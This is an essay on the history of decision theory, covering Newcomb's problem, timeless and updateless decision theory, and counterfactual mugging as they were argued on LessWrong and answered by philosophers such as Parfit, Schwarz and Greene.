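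Derek Parfit disagreed in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), comparing dispositions with beliefs. The usefulness of a belief doesn't make it true, and likewise the rationality of acquiring a disposition doesn't make it rational to act on. By 1993 Gauthier himself had retreated to the view that following through on a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if they had never adopted the plan. This view still supports keeping a promise that has already brought a benefit, but no longer supports carrying out a threat that has failed.

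Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, applies the objection to a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one case, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under the theory, this person should refuse, because blackmailers seldom bother people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that this person is already being blackmailed and so can no longer avoid it. Among people already facing the demand, those who pay do better, though refusers may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer demands.

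Schwarz doesn't object to binding oneself before the prediction, but he thinks that someone who later takes one box is carrying out a plan, not making a decision. Yudkowsky needs more than this, because his agents are supposed to make a fresh decision to take one box when they see the boxes. The Alphabetical Box commits him to agreeing with Parfit that a useful disposition can be a bad guide to rational choice. He disagrees only about decision-determined problems, where he thinks getting the best results is all it takes for a rule to be right. Parfit's comparison doesn't refute this view, but I don't see anything in the 2008 essay that establishes it either.

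### What the comparison measures

People often count one-boxers' winnings in favour of EDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this success does not generalise. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential theorist who sees the million takes both, because choosing gives no further evidence about whether it is there. A reliable predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so evidential theorists end up as poor as causal ones.

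Greene still thinks success should decide between theories, and treats the dispute as one about experimental design. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the boxes fixed, two-boxing gains $1,000. If the experimenter varies the decision theory people use and lets the predictor respond, people whose theories recommend one box gain nearly $1 million. In the smoking lesion case, neither change affects who has the lesion, so smoking does better in both experiments. McClennen's theory, on which people stick to their resolutions, fails Greene's test because someone who had no warning has made no resolution. Yudkowsky's "without need of precommitment" is meant to cover that case.

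However, if the prediction came before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot have caused it, and Greene says his experiment then no longer measures the theory. This limit is much like the cut-off date in the CDT agent's rewritten self.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one theory. Moving everyone from CDT to EDT costs each person the visible $1,000 but may raise the chance of a full opaque box. At the usual stakes, EDT does better if this causal effect is more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, the chance doesn't rise and CDT does better.

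In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Radford Neal argues that realistic predictors would be of this second kind, sorting people into categories, and that people facing them should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, and CDT itself would then recommend one box, for much the same reason that cousin_it gave in 2009. If Neal is right, a CDT agent may seldom need to precommit, because a resolution wouldn't change the agent's category, and an agent that might be in a simulation would one-box anyway. But Neal's standard problem is about human beings, while Yudkowsky's parenthesis is about programs, whose code a predictor might read.

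### The missing rule

The post doesn't state the rule, and Yudkowsky's account of Gloria a year later mostly describes what such a rule would achieve. He assumes she already knows what each sort of choice yields, but an actual theory has to explain how an agent could work that out. He wrote in 2010 that he had never seen a formal way to compare the expected utility of whole decision algorithms, so claims of reflective consistency could only be checked problem by problem.

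Timeless decision theory, which he had by then begun to publish, did badly on one such check. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined submitting an AI to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against AIs that run the timeless theory and know its source code. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If the submitted AI runs CDT, each timeless AI considers itself equally likely to be facing that AI or another timeless one. The timeless AI expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and the CDT agent defects and gets 6. A timeless agent in the CDT agent's place would get only 5, and would therefore have reason to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky replied that the example could be said to fall outside the class of problems for which he claimed consistency, because the other AIs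 respond to how the submitted AI decides as well as to what it does. He did not mention this limit in the April 2009 post.

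## From the comments to timeless and updateless decision theory

Readers of the April post had to guess the rule behind it, and one came close to describing updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looks best before it takes any observation into account. Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai developed UDT on LessWrong over the following months. Yudkowsky outlined his own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), there in August.

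### Guesses and objections under the post

A commenter on *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* asked Yudkowsky, "Why is your view not easily summarized?" The commenter thought a fairly simple rule met all of his requirements. Under this rule, the agent considers every state the world might be in and everything it might observe, and works out once what it would most want to commit to doing in each case. When it later observes something, it looks up the answer and acts on it without redoing the calculation. Because the agent acts this way by default, it doesn't need to actually make the commitment.

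The commenter was probably Nesov, who made much the same suggestion more briefly while defending *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on 19 March 2009. The question also suggests a date before 19 August, when Yudkowsky published a summary.

Another commenter objected that an observation can tell an agent which person it is, and that different people want different things. Suppose a machine makes either one copy of somebody (with probability 0.99) or two copies (0.01). It then picks one of the resulting two or three people at random to choose between two options, without telling them how many people there are. Option A gives the chooser a pleasant experience and everyone else an unpleasant one. Option B does the reverse. Beforehand, B looks slightly better, because it gives 1.01 people a pleasant experience on average, while A gives only one person a pleasant experience. But a chooser who cares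 mainly about their own experiences will pick A. The objector let only one person choose so that nobody could argue, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that the copies would all reason alike and cooperate.

The first commenter replied that joining a copying experiment is one more thing an agent can plan for. A strictly reflectively consistent agent can't let its preferences change when it learns which copy it is, so the proposal was "of course not for human beings". This concedes quite a lot, because someone may have no reason of their own to follow a plan that an earlier self made for the benefit of all the copies. The proposal suits agents whose preferences stay the same whoever they turn out to be. A programmer could perhaps build such an agent, but most people probably aren't like that.

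A third commenter, with a background in mathematics, had tried to read Ledwig's dissertation and wrote that it "read like total gibberish". This was almost certainly cousin_it, because the comment refers to a case in "my post" that matches the brain scanner in *Formalizing Newcomb's*. Cousin_it did understand Ledwig's remark that the predictor could be a friend who knows the person well, but thought it seemed instructively wrong. The person could ask a second friend, who knows them equally well, for a prediction and then do the opposite, so the whole problem might be self-contradictory.

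One commenter replied that anyone can make a predictor wrong by flipping a coin, but that averaging more than $1 million is hard. The trick with the second friend illustrates this. Suppose the two friends always agree. A person they predict will one-box takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, but a person they predict will two-box opens only the opaque box and gets nothing. If the friends are equally likely to make either prediction, the trick earns $500,500 on average. Another commenter suggested one-boxing with a probability of 51%, so that an Omega that knows the odds but not the result fills the box. That would earn $1,000,490 on average, unless Omega follows Newcomb's own stipulation and leaves the box empty for people who randomise.

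cousin_it did have a point about vagueness. Nobody in the thread explained how a friend's guess depends on the choice, and TDT needs an answer to that.

### Timeless decision theory

On 20 July, Yudkowsky posted a list of problems that his timeless decision theory (TDT) couldn't solve, though he still hadn't published the theory itself. By 13 August, Wei Dai seems to have lost patience. His *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) begins by remarking that there was little hope of seeing TDT soon, and offers an alternative that combines ideas from LessWrong with some of his own. Yudkowsky responded on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which opens with Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky could have saved people a lot of guessing by saying earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty.

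Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a known computation. Yudkowsky's example is a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication may know exactly how both calculators work and still not know what they will display. If that person then learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, they will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

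This causes trouble for causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Much of their theory comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his framework, if neither of two events causes the other, an observer who knows everything that feeds into both should learn nothing more about one from the other. The observer here knows the complete starting state of both calculators, yet the displays are still correlated. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the unknown answer to 123 × 456, with arrows running to both displays. This node behaves like an ordinary common cause. For example, if two slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, an observer will reasonably take the first two displays as evidence about the true answer.

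An agent's decision is also the output of a computation. Under TDT, the agent:

1. draws a causal graph that includes a node for the unknown output of its own decision computation, with arrows to everything that depends on that output
2. takes as given what it knows about the starting state of the computation, including its own desires
3. sets the output node to each available act in turn, and recalculates everything downstream of the node while leaving the rest alone
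4. chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

As a formula, the agent picks the act A that maximises

Σ u(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over the outcomes O, u(O) is the value of an outcome, and "□→" means "if this were so, that would follow". CDT also uses counterfactuals, but it asks what would follow from a different physical act, while TDT asks what would follow if the computation had a different result. "This computation" is the one evaluating the formula, so an agent that tried to predict its own output first might never finish. Setting the node directly avoids the regress, as *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) explains.

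In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output node to the person's hand and to Omega's earlier prediction, so setting the node to "one box" changes both. The expected values are the same as under EDT, so a TDT agent takes one box. In the chewing gum case, no arrow runs from the output to the gene. The agent already knows its own desires, so it treats the chance of having the gene as fixed and chews. TDT therefore identifies the kind of difference between the two cases that Nozick had asked for.

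TDT also offers a reply to Ellery Eells, who held that people who know their own beliefs and desires learn nothing more about the prediction from their choice. The calculator example suggests that someone can know exactly how a computation starts and still be unsure how it ends until they run it, so their choice can still be evidence of what Omega worked out. TDT also avoids Spohn's problem with people who hear about the boxes only after the prediction. It doesn't require an earlier decision, because Omega can reach the answer before the person does, just as one calculator can finish before the other.

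The weak point is the arrow from the output to the prediction. If the agent's computation in fact yields "two boxes", it can no more yield "one box" than 123 × 456 can equal 56,086. Yudkowsky has no general method for working out what would follow from such an impossibility. He admits that the theory is incomplete for computations that are only loosely correlated with the agent's, and for those that reason about the agent without simulating it.

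Ledwig's friend is an example of this gap. The arrow is easy to justify if Omega simulates the person, but a friend may be guessing from the person's temperament and upbringing. If the guess depends only on those, a timeless agent should treat it as fixed and take both boxes. Yudkowsky responds that causal theorists simply take their counterfactuals as given, and that TDT, set up correctly, solves 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature.

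### Counterfactual mugging

One problem TDT didn't solve was Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, which never lies, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and it asks a person for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the person $10,000, but only if it had predicted that they would pay on tails. The person hadn't heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

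| | Tails | Heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would pay** | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| **Would refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The value of paying is −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950. But the person already knows that the coin landed tails, and from there paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. This is harder to accept than one-boxing. A one-boxer leaves with a million dollars, while someone who pays Omega gets nothing back. Nesov even asks readers to suppose that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel worlds too, so the payer can't take comfort in the thought that another version of them got rich. (The case may be older than Nesov's post. A commenter noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar one of Korff's in 2007.)

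On the most natural reading of Yudkowsky's formula, a timeless agent refuses to pay. Its answer affects what Omega would have done if the coin had landed heads, but the agent has already ruled out heads, and the "rest of universe" that it takes as given includes the coin. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be someone who pays, so it would have had a reason to rewrite itself. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined. Yudkowsky thought a reflectively consistent agent should pay, but in July he admitted he had no general theory that gave that result.

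UDT does have that result. Dai models the agent as a program, S, that takes everything the agent remembers and observes as input and outputs a decision. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. S picks the output that makes the larger program turn out best, counting every part that depends on what S does with that input, even branches that the input rules out. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses always ends with $100, so paying is again $4,950 better on average. Seeing how the coin landed makes no difference, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) points out, because the agent never updates on it.

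An updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, S draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white ones, and scores points for stating accurate probabilities that the next ball is red. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Ordinary updating gives the same numbers. The two methods can give different answers when the outcome depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation.

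Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time. Dai corrected this in a February 2010 post, "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". The change matters when, for example, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either button, but a plan covering both numbers can assign each copy a different one. The commenter under the April post had proposed a single optimisation over all possible observations, which is closer to the corrected version than to Dai's original.

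Several readers of Nesov's post thought paying was absurd. One invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a person will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Nesov answered that the commitment is to pay in exactly the situation described, and others added that once Omega has appeared, No-mega is still very unlikely. But a strictly updateless agent can't use Omega's appearance to change its starting probabilities, so if the two beings seemed equally likely before it met either, it should refuse. UDT's recommendations therefore depend heavily on an agent's initial probabilities, and Dai's post doesn't explain where these should come from.

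### Sending a program to play

Predicting other agents that use the same theory is harder still. The commenter who thought that a timeless agent would do better to submit a CDT program was thinking of a three-player game. In the full version, under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Omega has built two timeless AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, and neither can modify itself. Both read the source code of the program the third player submits. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it faces.

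Yudkowsky suggested that the game fell outside the theory's intended range. He also asked what would happen if the timeless AIs always defected once they saw that the third player had submitted a CDT program. That program would then get only 1 instead of 6, so the player would do better to submit a timeless one, which gets 5. But if the AIs carried out this threat, each would expect 1 instead of the 2.5 it could have expected if both had cooperated. The player might also submit a CDT program anyway, hoping that the AIs would back down. Yudkowsky called the question of "who acts first" in such negotiations an open problem, and said he would not try much of his reasoning about it in real life.

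The 2010 paper makes a more limited claim than the April post. In its abstract, Yudkowsky writes that evidential and causal agents would choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems". He and Nate Soares later presented functional decision theory, which kept TDT's central idea that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure occurs. They still judged a theory by how well its followers do. Agents who follow functional decision theory leave the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent and they can see the million. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers this irrational.

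### How much the post influenced

The April post was probably less influential than it looks from the dates. Nesov had published counterfactual mugging 18 days earlier. Dai posted "Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma" about twelve hours after the April post, but LessWrong users had been arguing about Newcomb's problem all week, so the timing is weak evidence that the April post prompted Dai's.

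Yudkowsky's and Dai's own accounts of what they were responding to are better evidence. Yudkowsky labels *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* a follow-up to his 2008 essay and to Dai's post, but not to the April post. Dai credits discussions on LessWrong in general. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) starts with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe on waking if they may have forgotten an earlier waking. It also includes how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. Dai's interests were therefore much wider than Newcomb's problem.

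The commenter's sketch of a single optimisation is the best candidate for a real contribution because it closely resembles the later theory. If Nesov wrote it, though, Yudkowsky's post probably prompted him to write down an idea he already had. Dai's August post doesn't trace UDT to that comment.

The link to Ledwig's dissertation had a mixed reception too. When Yudkowsky recommended it again in August, a commenter objected that it was too old to cover the theory of dispositions they thought relevant. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that people had discussed dispositions and precommitment from the beginning, and that the new part of TDT was putting logical uncertainty into causal graphs. On that account, the dissertation was useful background, but the main idea of TDT came from elsewhere.

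Yudkowsky may have had more influence on which answer LessWrong's readers favoured. In 2013, Carl Shulman asked in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* why their answers differed so much from those of philosophers. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had argued forcefully for one-boxing as the way to win, and that most philosophers had not met the problem through him. If so, a one-sided introduction may account for part of the difference, though another commenter said that thinking about AIs able to simulate people had made the problem seem less contrived. The April post is an unlikely cause, because it doesn't argue for one-boxing and it refers readers to a dissertation whose author leans towards CDT. Only one person in the post's thread mentions having read any of the dissertation, and that person found it gibberish.
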